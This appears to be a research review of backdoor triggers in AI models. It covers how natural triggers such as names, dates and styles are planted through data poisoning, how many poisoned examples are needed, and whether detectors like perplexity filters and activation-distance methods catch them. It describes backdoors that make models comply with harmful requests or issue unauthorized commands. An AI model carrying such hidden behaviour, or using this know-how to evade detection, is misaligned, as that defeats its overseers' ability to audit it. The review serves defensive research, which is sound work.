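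Even the comment triggers worked partly through their meaning, not only their exact wording. When the researchers replaced a comment with an English sentence that had the same meaning but was not in the training data, models trained on one comment at the 5% rate still inserted the malicious line 14.5% to 22% of the time. An auditor who guesses the idea behind a trigger but not its wording might therefore see the hidden behavior, though most attempts would fail.

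These results come from one small model, and only an add-on set of weights was trained. A larger model might learn structural triggers more easily. The comparison is still the clearest evidence that some natural-looking triggers are hard to learn, and it suggests that their form is the cause.

### A person as the trigger

If diffuse triggers were always hard to learn, a trigger with no fixed wording should also be learned poorly. *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models by Hughes and colleagues, includes such a trigger. It also covers much larger models, since the researchers planted backdoors in six models with between one and 70 billion parameters.

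The five kinds of trigger in the collection are the word "pls", a statement that the year is 2027 (clean prompts say 2026), a set of phrases for Joe Biden, the whole prompt rewritten in Gen Z slang, and a famous person as the subject of the prompt. The hidden behaviors are complying with harmful requests, labeling harmful prompts as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and being negative about the famous person.

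For the first three behaviors, the training data paired each poisoned prompt with a copy that had no trigger and a normal response. For the famous person, the clean counterparts were similar prompts about other subjects. Every set also included general instructions with ordinary answers, so that the model kept its other abilities. There were 1,000 clean examples in total, so the usual poisoning rate of 10% required only about 110 poisoned ones.

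The table shows the attack success rate for the strongest backdoor of each type, with the false activation rate in parentheses.

| Hidden behavior | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Labels harmful prompts safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
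| Very negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negative about one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The person trigger is the most natural in the collection, and it was among the easiest to train into a model. Its success rate was between 55% and 100%, and its false activation rate was never above 3%. Each of the other behaviors failed badly in at least one model. Model size made no consistent difference, since the negative tone worked in the 1B model but almost never in the 70B model.

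These results count against the simple claim that natural triggers are harder to learn, but they don't refute it, because the trigger and the behavior vary together. Hughes and colleagues used the person as a trigger only for negativity about that person, and never used "pls" to trigger that behavior. Criticizing a famous person may be easier to teach than, for example, complying with harmful requests, which has to overcome the model's earlier safety training. The closest comparison is with the very negative tone, where the OLMo model reached 5% with its best trigger, compared with 92% for the person. But a negative answer about wind power is a stranger output than a negative answer about a celebrity.

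Both kinds of negativity needed more passes through the training data than the other two behaviors, so a high final success rate doesn't mean the model learned quickly. The prompts about the person also came from a different source than those for the other behaviors.

It is also unclear how far the trigger was a concept rather than a name. The 60 test prompts all named the person, so a model that had only learned the name as a string would have passed. The false activation rate comes from 100 prompts that didn't mention the person, which is an easier test than prompts about similar people. When Hughes and colleagues tried related names on a Llama 8B model that had learned the phrases for Joe Biden, names of other presidents set off the behavior up to 97% of the time. A trigger can therefore be much broader than intended even when the false activation rate is close to zero.

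The conflict calculation fits this case too. The clean examples in the fine-tuning data are about other subjects, so the data contained few if any neutral answers about the person. The models must have read a great deal about the person in pretraining, but roughly a hundred poisoned examples still changed how they answered.

### How many examples does a natural trigger need?

In the best-known result on how much poisoned data a backdoor needs, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well in models of very different sizes. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. A backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German also depended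 on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

The triggers in these experiments were fixed strings or phrases, and the conflict calculation suggests that this matters. Let f be the share of clean examples that contain the trigger, and N the number of clean examples. Then n_c is f × N, and the ceiling on success becomes:

> q = n_p / (n_p + f × N)

Adding clean data weakens the backdoor only if the trigger also occurs in clean data, because N drops out of the formula when f is zero. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 100,000 documents. A collection of 10 million documents then has 100 clean uses, so 250 poisoned documents give a ceiling of 71%. A collection of 200 million has 2,000 clean uses, and the ceiling falls to 11%. To keep the ceiling constant, the number of poisoned documents would have to grow in proportion to the data, an assumption that Souly and colleagues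 disproved for their own triggers.

A near-constant number of poisoned examples should therefore be enough for triggers that are almost absent from the clean data, but there is no good reason to expect this for triggers that are common in it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow range of backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviors need more examples. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding in its summary to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Both caveats are about the behavior, and the trigger's frequency in clean data is a separate limit.

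Pallakonda and colleagues extended the result to a natural trigger and a more complex behavior. They trained their four-billion-parameter agent 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if its success rate was at least 90%. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when these made up nearly half of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned conversations did not reliably predict whether a backdoor would be installed. Backdoors were installed in 22 of 48 runs with a share of 25% to 35%, but in only 6 of 17 runs with a share of 35% to 45%.

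Near the threshold, success depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations differed only in their random seed, and their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost the same, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which models had a working backdoor.

The threshold of 750 is three times the 250 documents that were enough in pretraining, but the difference may not be due to the natural trigger. The two experiments also differ in the behavior, the stage of training and the definition of success, and Pallakonda and colleagues ran no matching series with an unusual string. The names that Sivapiromrat and colleagues used are also natural triggers, and they needed no more than 150 examples each.

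The number of clean conversations also affected how often the backdoors activated falsely. Among the installed backdoors, 31 of 36 had a false activation rate of at most 2% when there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones. When most of the conversations were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did. With 795 clean conversations, the median false activation rate was 94%, so the agents issued the unauthorized command almost regardless of the date. This agrees with what Clarke and colleagues found about clean examples, which show a model when not to produce the behavior.

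The conflict calculation may explain why the change happens when the two numbers are equal. For a model that has not yet learned to tell the years apart, the only shared feature is that the prompt contains a date, so q is the share of poisoned conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues used greedy decoding in this experiment, so such a model would produce the behavior on almost every prompt with a date once q passed 50%.

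But their clean conversations never contained the year 2026, so adding more of them could not create a conflict about the trigger. A direct test would keep the poisoned conversations fixed and add 2026 to more and more of the clean ones. If the calculation is right, the success rate under greedy decoding should stay high until the number of clean conversations containing 2026 approaches the number of poisoned ones, and then drop sharply, unless the model finds another feature that separates the two.

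## Can a natural trigger be told apart from an ordinary feature of the data?

A model learns many links between input features and outputs, and almost all of them are legitimate. A detector that examines training data has to distinguish the trigger from the other features. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can do this without making assumptions, because a trigger is just a feature of the data.

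Their first example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the label "cat" unchanged. A cat in a hat is plausible, and every label was correct. But a classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else.

Their second example uses unmodified training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". Adding deer antlers can likewise make a classifier answer "deer" on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. These examples are less convincing than the hats, because a tennis ball in a picture is a good reason to answer "tennis ball", while a hat is no evidence of a cat.

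Suppose most of the animals wearing hats in a dataset are cats. An attacker could have arranged this, or people may like to photograph cats in hats. If both histories produce the same files, a detector that uses only the files cannot tell them apart. That requires outside knowledge, such as how often people put hats on cats. In outlier detection, this knowledge usually comes from assuming that clean data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but nobody knows such a distribution for photographs or text.

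### What existing defenses assume

Khaddaj and colleagues found four kinds of assumption in existing defenses. A natural trigger does not break all of them.

| Assumption | How a defense uses it | Does a natural trigger break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate activations | Look for outliers in the activations | It can, if the model processes the trigger like any other feature |
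| The trigger has a certain structure, such as a small size | Search for triggers of that kind | Only if it also has the wrong form: the hat breaks this assumption, but the single word "entirely" would not |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Judge examples by their effect on accuracy | It can if the poisoned examples have correct labels, like the cats in hats |
| Features common enough to outnumber the poisoned examples are sufficient for good accuracy | Train models on separate parts of the data and let them vote | No, but real data often do |

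The third assumption can even favor the defender when the trigger is natural. If clean examples also contain the trigger, training on poisoned examples with wrong answers makes the model worse on those clean examples. A string that appears only in the poisoned examples does not have this effect.

Voting works against any kind of trigger, because each poisoned example can influence only one of the models. But many useful features occur in only a few examples, and splitting up the data makes them harder to learn. The defender must therefore either lose accuracy or accept a guarantee that covers only a small number of poisoned examples.

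### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no question about an input. For each feature, g(k) is the model's expected output on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. The output can be the probability that the model gives to the example's label, averaged over many training runs on random parts of the data. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

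> s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose that one trigger is easy to learn and another is hard, with these values of g(k):

| Training examples with the trigger (k) | Easy trigger | Hard trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 42% | 7% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% |
| 40 | 98% | 22% |
| 100 | 98% | 52% |

Between 10 and 20 examples, the easy trigger gains 40 percentage points, so its strength is about 4 points per example. The hard trigger gains 5 points, for a strength of 0.5. Beyond 40 examples, the easy trigger has reached its maximum and its strength is zero, while the hard trigger still gains 0.5 points per example.

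The assumption is that, at the value of k found in a typical training run, the trigger is stronger by some margin than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples. The argument for this is that a trigger only works if g is low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so g has to rise steeply somewhere. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one.

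A trigger that is easier to learn also tends to be easier to detect, because strength is the amount a model learns from each additional example. At these rates, the easy trigger needs 24 examples to reach 98% and the hard one needs 192. The hard trigger gains less from each example, so ordinary features are more likely to exceed its strength. Clean examples that contain the trigger weaken it further, but a natural trigger that occurs only in poisoned examples, such as the 2026 dates that Pallakonda and colleagues used, could be very strong.

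The argument for the assumption has two gaps. First, a steep rise somewhere does not make the trigger the strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a rare dog breed as a strong feature because a few pictures of it quickly improve accuracy on that breed, so a detector of strong features might remove those pictures. Second, a defender can have good reason to flag the weaker of two features if it is the one that makes the model do something harmful.

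To test the idea, they trained 100,000 small classifiers on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each of eight backdoors, with 1.5% to 10% of the pictures poisoned. They then estimated how much each training picture affects the output on every other picture, searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforce one another, and scored each picture by how often it appeared in one. The AUROC of these scores was between 0.74 and 0.96. In most settings they removed the 10% of pictures with the highest scores and trained again. Accuracy on triggered pictures, which had been as low as 11%, rose to between 83% and 85% for all eight backdoors, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

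An older defense based on the third assumption did slightly better than the new method on six of the eight backdoors. On one of the other two, it reached 71% accuracy on triggered pictures, compared with 85% for the new method.

The method initially had trouble with one backdoor for the same reason that the easy trigger's strength falls to zero in the table. Each model trained on half of the data and saw so many poisoned pictures that a few more made no difference. Even when the researchers used their knowledge of the poisoned pictures to calculate the trigger's strength directly, that strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of only 0.61. The AUROC was 0.99 when each model trained on 30% of the data instead. An easily learned trigger is therefore easy to detect only if the defender measures its strength before the model has fully learned it.

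The experiment tested eight backdoors, but not the hats on ImageNet cats that motivated the method. Nobody could train a large language model 100,000 times, so a defender would need a way to estimate strength with far less compute.

### A theorem against universal detectors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a related result about detecting whether a model has a backdoor. They consider a training set of N examples, where clean examples come from a probability distribution P₀ and poisoned examples from another, P_b. The detector receives the trained model and some additional clean examples. Its error α is the average of its miss rate and its false alarm rate, so random guessing gives α = 1/2.

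The theorem is about universal detectors, which must achieve the error α for every possible pair of distributions that differ enough. The measure of difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distance must be at least 1 − β for some small number β. If there are infinitely many possible examples, no universal detector can do better than guessing. If the number of possible examples is a finite number |X|, then a universal detector requires:

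> N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)) )

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound is only a few dozen examples for Iris, a table of flower measurements, but about 10^3697 for CIFAR-10. For text examples of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, |X| is 10^500 and the bound exceeds 10^248. More clean examples do not help, because the bound holds even for a detector given the full training data and the exact P₀.

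The square root in the formula suggests what the hard cases look like. Suppose that clean examples are spread evenly over a billion possible texts, and poisoned examples come from a hidden set of one million of them. Each poisoned text is ordinary by itself. The only clue is that texts repeat sooner than they would in clean data, as in the birthday problem, where two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday. The formula gives a minimum of about 1,270 examples, which is close to the square root of a million.

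If the two distributions do not overlap, β is zero and the bound disappears. A detector that knows P₀ exactly can then recognize a poisoned example because it could never occur in clean data. A trigger string that nobody writes fits this case. A natural trigger is closer to the hard case, because a poisoned example can look just like a clean one. However, real auditors never know P₀ exactly, even when the trigger is unusual.

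The theorem is about universal detectors, which must handle every possible clean distribution, including random sequences of tokens that look nothing like language, and every attack on each distribution. It does not rule out a detector that works on English chat for a known range of attacks. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection works in specific cases, and conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the attacker or the data.

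Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, show how one such assumption can make detection possible. They study a game about flagging inputs at run time:

1. The attacker chooses an original yes-or-no function and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the function so that its answer to the trigger is different. The answers may change on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
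4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can learn from the function's answers to random inputs, predict its answer to the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which measures how flexible the class is and therefore how many examples are needed to learn a function in it. With unlimited computing power, the defender's probability of being wrong is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the error rate of guessing. Ignoring constants, a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million give an error probability of about one in a thousand.

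The trigger in this game is an ordinary input, so being in-distribution does not by itself make a trigger undetectable. Detection here depends on how many ordinary inputs the hidden behavior affects. If ε in the example rises to one in a thousand, the guarantee no longer holds, because too many of the answers the defender learns from show the hidden behavior. Frequent triggers are therefore harder for this defender to detect, although they give an auditor who can recognize the bad behavior more chances to see it.

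The defender's advantage comes from the random choice of trigger. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and they could choose one that makes the two cases in the last step look alike. The guarantee also means little for large neural networks, because their VC dimension is very large.

Cryptography gives a different kind of limit on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that some models can contain backdoors that no efficient detector can find. But according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the constructions that extend to language models are still far from practical.

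### Triggers that nobody planted

The tennis ball is one of many such cases. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for features that reliably cause a wrong answer. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one model that judges movie reviews, inserting "tomatoes" changed the verdict from positive to negative on 90% of test reviews. In an ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong answer for 94% of test pictures.

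The main cause seems to be the training data. The researchers constructed triggers that worked on three image classifiers, then tried the triggers on classifiers with different designs but the same training data. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. The models had probably learned the same misleading shortcuts. Reese and colleagues give the example of a link between cows and grass.

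*Securing Code Understanding* reports similar triggers in code models across 44 combinations of model, task and target. The triggers made one model misjudge whether code was defective 68% of the time on average, but when models summarized or repaired code, the success rate was usually below 10%. One trigger was the variable name "filename", which occurs in 3.7% of the Python functions in the dataset. In a search for code to "read credentials from file", renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure snippet from sixth place to second.

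This trigger comes from a useful association, since code that contains "filename" often concerns files. A detector that treated every such association as an attack would flag much of what the model has correctly learned. But a trigger that nobody planted can also be unusual. Other triggers in the same study were strange combinations such as "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice".

The same study tested the assumption that triggered inputs have separate activations. In the last layer of one model, planted triggers moved the activations by 7.82 units on average, compared with 2.82 for unplanted ones. Inputs with planted triggers formed a separate cluster, while those with unplanted triggers mixed with clean inputs. But the planted triggers worked almost every time and the unplanted ones much less often, so part of the difference may reflect how strongly each trigger affects the output.

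### Separating planted triggers from unplanted ones

Unplanted triggers cause false alarms when a defender searches a model for any small change that flips its answer. In one round of the TrojAI competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had triggers that looked much like planted ones. In one clean model, two classes of traffic sign were both blue octagons and differed only in the symbol at the center. A scanner found that adding a patch resembling one of the symbols made the model classify the first sign as the second, and wrongly reported a backdoor.

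Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, developed a test for such cases. Suppose that a scanner has found a trigger that turns class A into class B:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes ordinary pictures of A from ordinary pictures of B. Exchanging the values of these neurons between the two has to flip the model's answer in both directions.
2. Find the corresponding set for pictures of A with and without the trigger.
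3. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that normally separate the classes, so treat it as unplanted. If they don't, report a backdoor.

On that round's models with polygon-shaped triggers, the original scanner detected 254 of 276 backdoored models but also flagged 218 of the 552 clean ones. With the additional test, it detected 198 backdoored models and flagged 19 clean ones. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 88%, but the scanner missed 56 more backdoored models.

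The test assumes that a planted trigger uses different features from the ones the model ordinarily relies on. This may be false for a natural trigger, and it can be false even for an odd-looking one. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied the Gaperon models, in which planted phrases switch the output language. It compared the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that matter most for the trigger with the ten that matter most for the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were in both groups. A test based on overlap could mistake such a backdoor for an ordinary feature.

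### From impossible to hopeless

The impossibility results concern detectors that make no assumptions or must work for every attack and every kind of data. A method that fails on some imaginable dataset may still work well on the models people actually use.

Detection success also depends heavily on the method. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP, the image-overlay method, on 20 ImageNet models with one type of unplanted trigger, and in 17 of them it missed at least 20% of triggered inputs. *BaDExpert* (2023) describes a detector that fine-tunes a copy of the model on wrong labels, so that the copy loses much of its normal ability but keeps its response to the trigger. On unplanted triggers in two image classifiers, its AUROC was 0.92 and 0.93, compared with an average of 0.99 in its main tests. Ranking errors were therefore seven or eight times as common, but the detector was still far better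 than guessing.

Such results are hard to compare without false alarm rates. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all published defenses were tested only on backdoored models, so it is unknown how often they would flag a clean one. In the TrojAI figures, for example, a scanner that caught 92% of the backdoored models also flagged 39% of the clean ones.

An auditor may not need to know whether someone planted a trigger. If the word "tomatoes" reverses a model's judgment of a review, the model has a fault whatever the cause, and the developer can try to fix it. In *Securing Code Understanding*, training two code models to ignore triggers found by a search reduced the triggers' success rates from 38% and 68% to below 2%. The difficulty of telling a planted trigger from an ordinary feature matters much more to someone who has to decide which training examples to delete or whether to accuse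 a supplier of sabotage.

Natural triggers can also expose a backdoor when similar objects activate it by accident. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used everyday accessories as triggers for face recognition. When the trigger was a bandana, similar items often activated the backdoor too. When it was sunglasses, this rarely happened, but only because three people in the clean training data wore ordinary eyeglasses. After the researchers removed those three people and trained new models, false activations became much more common.

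## Does anomaly detection miss natural triggers?

An anomaly detector compares each input with normal examples and flags inputs that differ from them. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behavior. Some detectors check whether the text itself is unusual, while others check whether the model processes it unusually.

A detector that looks for unusual text will fail if the trigger is so natural that triggered inputs are as typical as the rest of the traffic, because any threshold that flags them also flags a similar share of ordinary inputs. A detector that looks for unusual processing could still work, because the model has to do something different to produce the hidden behavior, even when the input is ordinary.

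### Unusual text

The best-known check on the text is ONION, a filter that Qi and colleagues published in 2021. Its premise, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains, is that a meaningless word inserted at random makes a text much harder for a language model to predict. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole text with an ordinary language model.
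2. Delete the i-th word and compute the perplexity pᵢ of the rest. Do this for every word in turn.
3. Give each word the suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, which is high if the text reads more smoothly without the word.
4. Treat any word whose score exceeds a threshold as a possible trigger.

In the earlier four-token example, inserting a strange token raised the perplexity from 3.2 to about 25. Deleting that token reverses the rise, so it scores about 22. Deleting any of the other tokens makes the perplexity rise, because the strange token then counts for more of the text, so the others all have negative scores. (This assumes that a deletion leaves the remaining probabilities unchanged, which is only roughly true.)

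Now suppose the trigger is a topic, such as a certain politician. The prompt is ordinary text whose words fit their context, and deleting such a word rarely makes a text much more predictable. The topic also doesn't depend on any single word. If the token probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, as in the example without the strange token, the highest score is about 0.45, the same as for a prompt on any other subject with those probabilities.

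The scores also depend on the length of the text. In the 100-token version of the example, the strange token scores only 0.34, so a threshold of 10 would miss it. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch it but also flag an ordinary word in the short text.

The filter often fails even when the trigger is an inserted word. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested it against two kinds of backdoor that use inserted words. Against one of them, on movie reviews, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 61%, but accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92% to 79%, probably because the filter also deleted words that the classifier needed. Across all nine tasks, 18% to 78% of attacks with that backdoor still succeeded. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports that when the trigger left the sentence structure intact, the filter missed many more triggered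 sentences than it caught.

### When the style stands out and the word does not

An analysis by Zhao and colleagues contradicts the idea that checks on the text find inserted words but miss diffuse triggers. They turned texts into numerical representations and measured the similarity of every pair within a group. A similarity of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

| Group of inputs | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
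|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Text with an inserted trigger token | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Text rewritten in a style such as that of the Bible | 0.99 | 0.00 |

By this measure, the inserted token makes almost no difference, while the rewritten texts are nearly indistinguishable from one another because the style dominates their representations and hides the differences in content. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a defender could easily intercept such inputs before they reach the model.

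That conclusion doesn't follow, because the similarity is a property of the rewritten prompts as a group. They could all lie close together while each one lies well within the range of clean prompts. Similarly, in a town where adults are between 150 and 190 centimeters tall, a club whose members are all exactly 171 centimeters tall would be very strange, but each member's height would be ordinary. The averages in the table don't show whether individual rewritten prompts lie well within the clean range.

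For a defender who monitors the traffic as a whole, the problem is that a few similar prompts barely change the average similarity. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are in Bible style, only 45 of the 499,500 possible pairs consist of two such prompts, so their high similarity raises the overall average by about 0.00001. The defender would have to find the cluster first, and ordinary traffic also has tight clusters, such as prompts that a program fills in from a template.

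Zhao and colleagues also found that the rewritten texts share almost no words with the originals, but a defender has no original to compare a prompt with. A natural style, such as an ordinary formal tone, might also form a cluster, but that cluster would include many harmless prompts.

The same paper shows that results can differ greatly when the defender examines the model instead of the text. Zhao and colleagues planted a backdoor in BERT, an older language model, and measured similarity in its output representations. Texts with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another, but only 0.08 to clean texts. In a BERT model without the backdoor, the figures were 0.65 and 0.97. The gap is unusually large because this type of backdoor is designed to tie each trigger to a fixed internal pattern. Still, the kind of trigger that barely changed the similarity of the inputs greatly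 changed the model's output representations.

### Combining the two

The perplexity filter also raises false alarms, because many legitimate words are uncommon where they occur. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, address this by also measuring how much each word affects the output. Their method is for language models that fill in many masked positions at once instead of writing from left to right. It hides one prompt token at a time and calculates two quantities:

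- influence, which is how much the model's predictions for the answer change when the token is hidden
- independence, which is m / (m + c), where c is the probability that the model gives the token when it has the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability it gives when the whole prompt is hidden

A token's suspicion score is its influence on the answer multiplied by how poorly it fits its context. In a request for a poem, the word "poem" strongly influences the answer but usually fits its context, while an odd typo fits badly but hardly changes the answer. Both should score lower than a word that fits badly and strongly influences the answer.

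The method detected 99.3% of triggered inputs across 40 combinations of backdoor and model, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The best of seven older methods that the researchers adapted for comparison detected 54.8%.

A natural word can therefore score high if its influence is strong enough. In one of the models, the trigger was the word "Please". But the independence factor favors words that don't fit their context. A token whose probability rises from 1% to 9% because of the context has an independence of 0.1, while one whose probability falls from 9% to 1% has an independence of 0.9, so the first needs nine times as much influence to reach the same score. A topic is even harder to detect this way, because when one word is hidden, the others usually still reveal the topic.

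### Unusual processing

The idea of looking for unusual processing instead of unusual inputs comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a model that predicts what the cameras around a vault will show. The model might predict the same picture of a diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC hopes to flag the tampering case by detecting that the model's processing is unusual, without first having to understand everything the model does.

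The standard way to attempt this is to measure distance in activation space from trusted inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally. The usual formula is the Mahalanobis distance:

> d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the list of activations for the new input, and μ is the list of average activations over the trusted inputs. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each activation varies over the trusted inputs and which activations tend to rise and fall together.

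Suppose that a model has two activations, a and b, which both average 5 with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The formula then becomes:

> d² = ( (a − 5)² − 1.6 (a − 5)(b − 5) + (b − 5)² ) / 0.36

An input with activations (7, 7) has a distance of 2.1, while one with (7, 3) has a distance of 6.3, even though each activation is two standard deviations from its average in both cases. The second distance is larger because trusted inputs often have two high activations together but hardly ever one high and one low. The method might therefore work on a natural trigger, which could produce an unusual combination of activations while leaving each one within its usual range.

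*DUP* (2025) found that some layers reveal a backdoor much better than others, so it adds up the distances from only the most useful layers.

A more basic problem is that activations reflect the input as well as what the model does with it. A harmless input that is harder than the trusted ones might have activations of (8, 8), and a triggered input might have (6, 4). Both distances are 3.2, so the detector cannot tell them apart.

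### An ordinary name as the trigger

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, tests such detectors on models in which an ordinary first name is the trigger. The researchers trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a faulty rule if it contains Bob. For example, when a prompt with Bob's name asks whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, the model instead answers whether the city is in the Eastern Hemisphere. In the addition task, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

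The detector learned what is normal from Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. It then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. It took the outputs of linear probes at every layer and scored them by Mahalanobis distance. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95.

This success may be due in large part to the name "Alice", which appeared in every trusted prompt. A detector could do well by flagging prompts without that name, which amounts to checking for unusual text. EleutherAI therefore built a harder version with 16 "Alice-like" names that signal correct answers and 16 "Bob-like" names that signal the faulty rule. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names. None of the test names appeared in the trusted prompts, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated the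 faulty rule.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared the two versions using the same detector and base model. The additional names improved detection only on modular addition, and made it much worse on many other tasks. This comparison comes closer than most experiments to isolating the effect of an odd trigger, since the faulty rules stayed the same. But the trigger also changed from one name to a set of names, which could account for part of the drop.

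The table shows AUROC by task. The first column of results comes from the best type of detector in the original experiment, averaged over models. The other two columns average many detectors, including some weak ones, so comparisons between columns are only rough. An asterisk means the model barely learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

| Task | One name each | Many names, Mistral 7B | Many names, Llama 3.1 8B |
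|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.88* | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Population of a city | not tested | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.52* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.53* |
| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.42* |
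| Sentiment of a review | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

In the original experiment, detection was also weaker for capital cities (0.88) and book authors (0.79), where Bob's rule was hard for the models to learn.

The names are equally natural in every row, yet detection ranges from chance to nearly perfect, so the trigger's naturalness can't determine whether this kind of detector works. Arithmetic was easy for both models, and the best detector for each arithmetic task reached at least 0.97.

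Some detection failures occurred because Llama had barely learned the faulty rule, so there was little unusual processing to find. But Llama had learned the rule for population and sentiment, and the best AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues list for those tasks are only 0.58 and 0.74. Mistral hardly learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the detectors separated the two groups of names well. They also did about as well on questions where both rules give the same answer, so they were detecting which group a name belongs to, whether or not it led to an error.

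EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found a better predictor of detector success. For each layer, the researchers took the squared distance between the average activations for the two groups of names and divided it by the total variance of the activations. This ratio explained the Mahalanobis detector's performance well. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The two groups were less separated in Llama's activations than in Mistral's. An auditor can't calculate this ratio in advance, because that requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger.

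Other activation-based detectors hardly helped. One used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a small number of active features, and counted features that had never been active on trusted inputs. Its results correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis detector's, so it succeeded and failed on the same tasks. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

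### When normal inputs change too

In these experiments, the normal test questions were harder than the trusted ones. This is realistic, since people can more readily verify a model's behavior on easy questions. But it means a detector can flag normal behavior as misbehavior because the question is hard.

The science questions are the extreme case. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and less than 1% of the hard ones. Nearly every normal test question therefore had a correct answer that was almost absent from the trusted set. This probably contributed to the poor results, though the researchers hadn't intended such a large shift.

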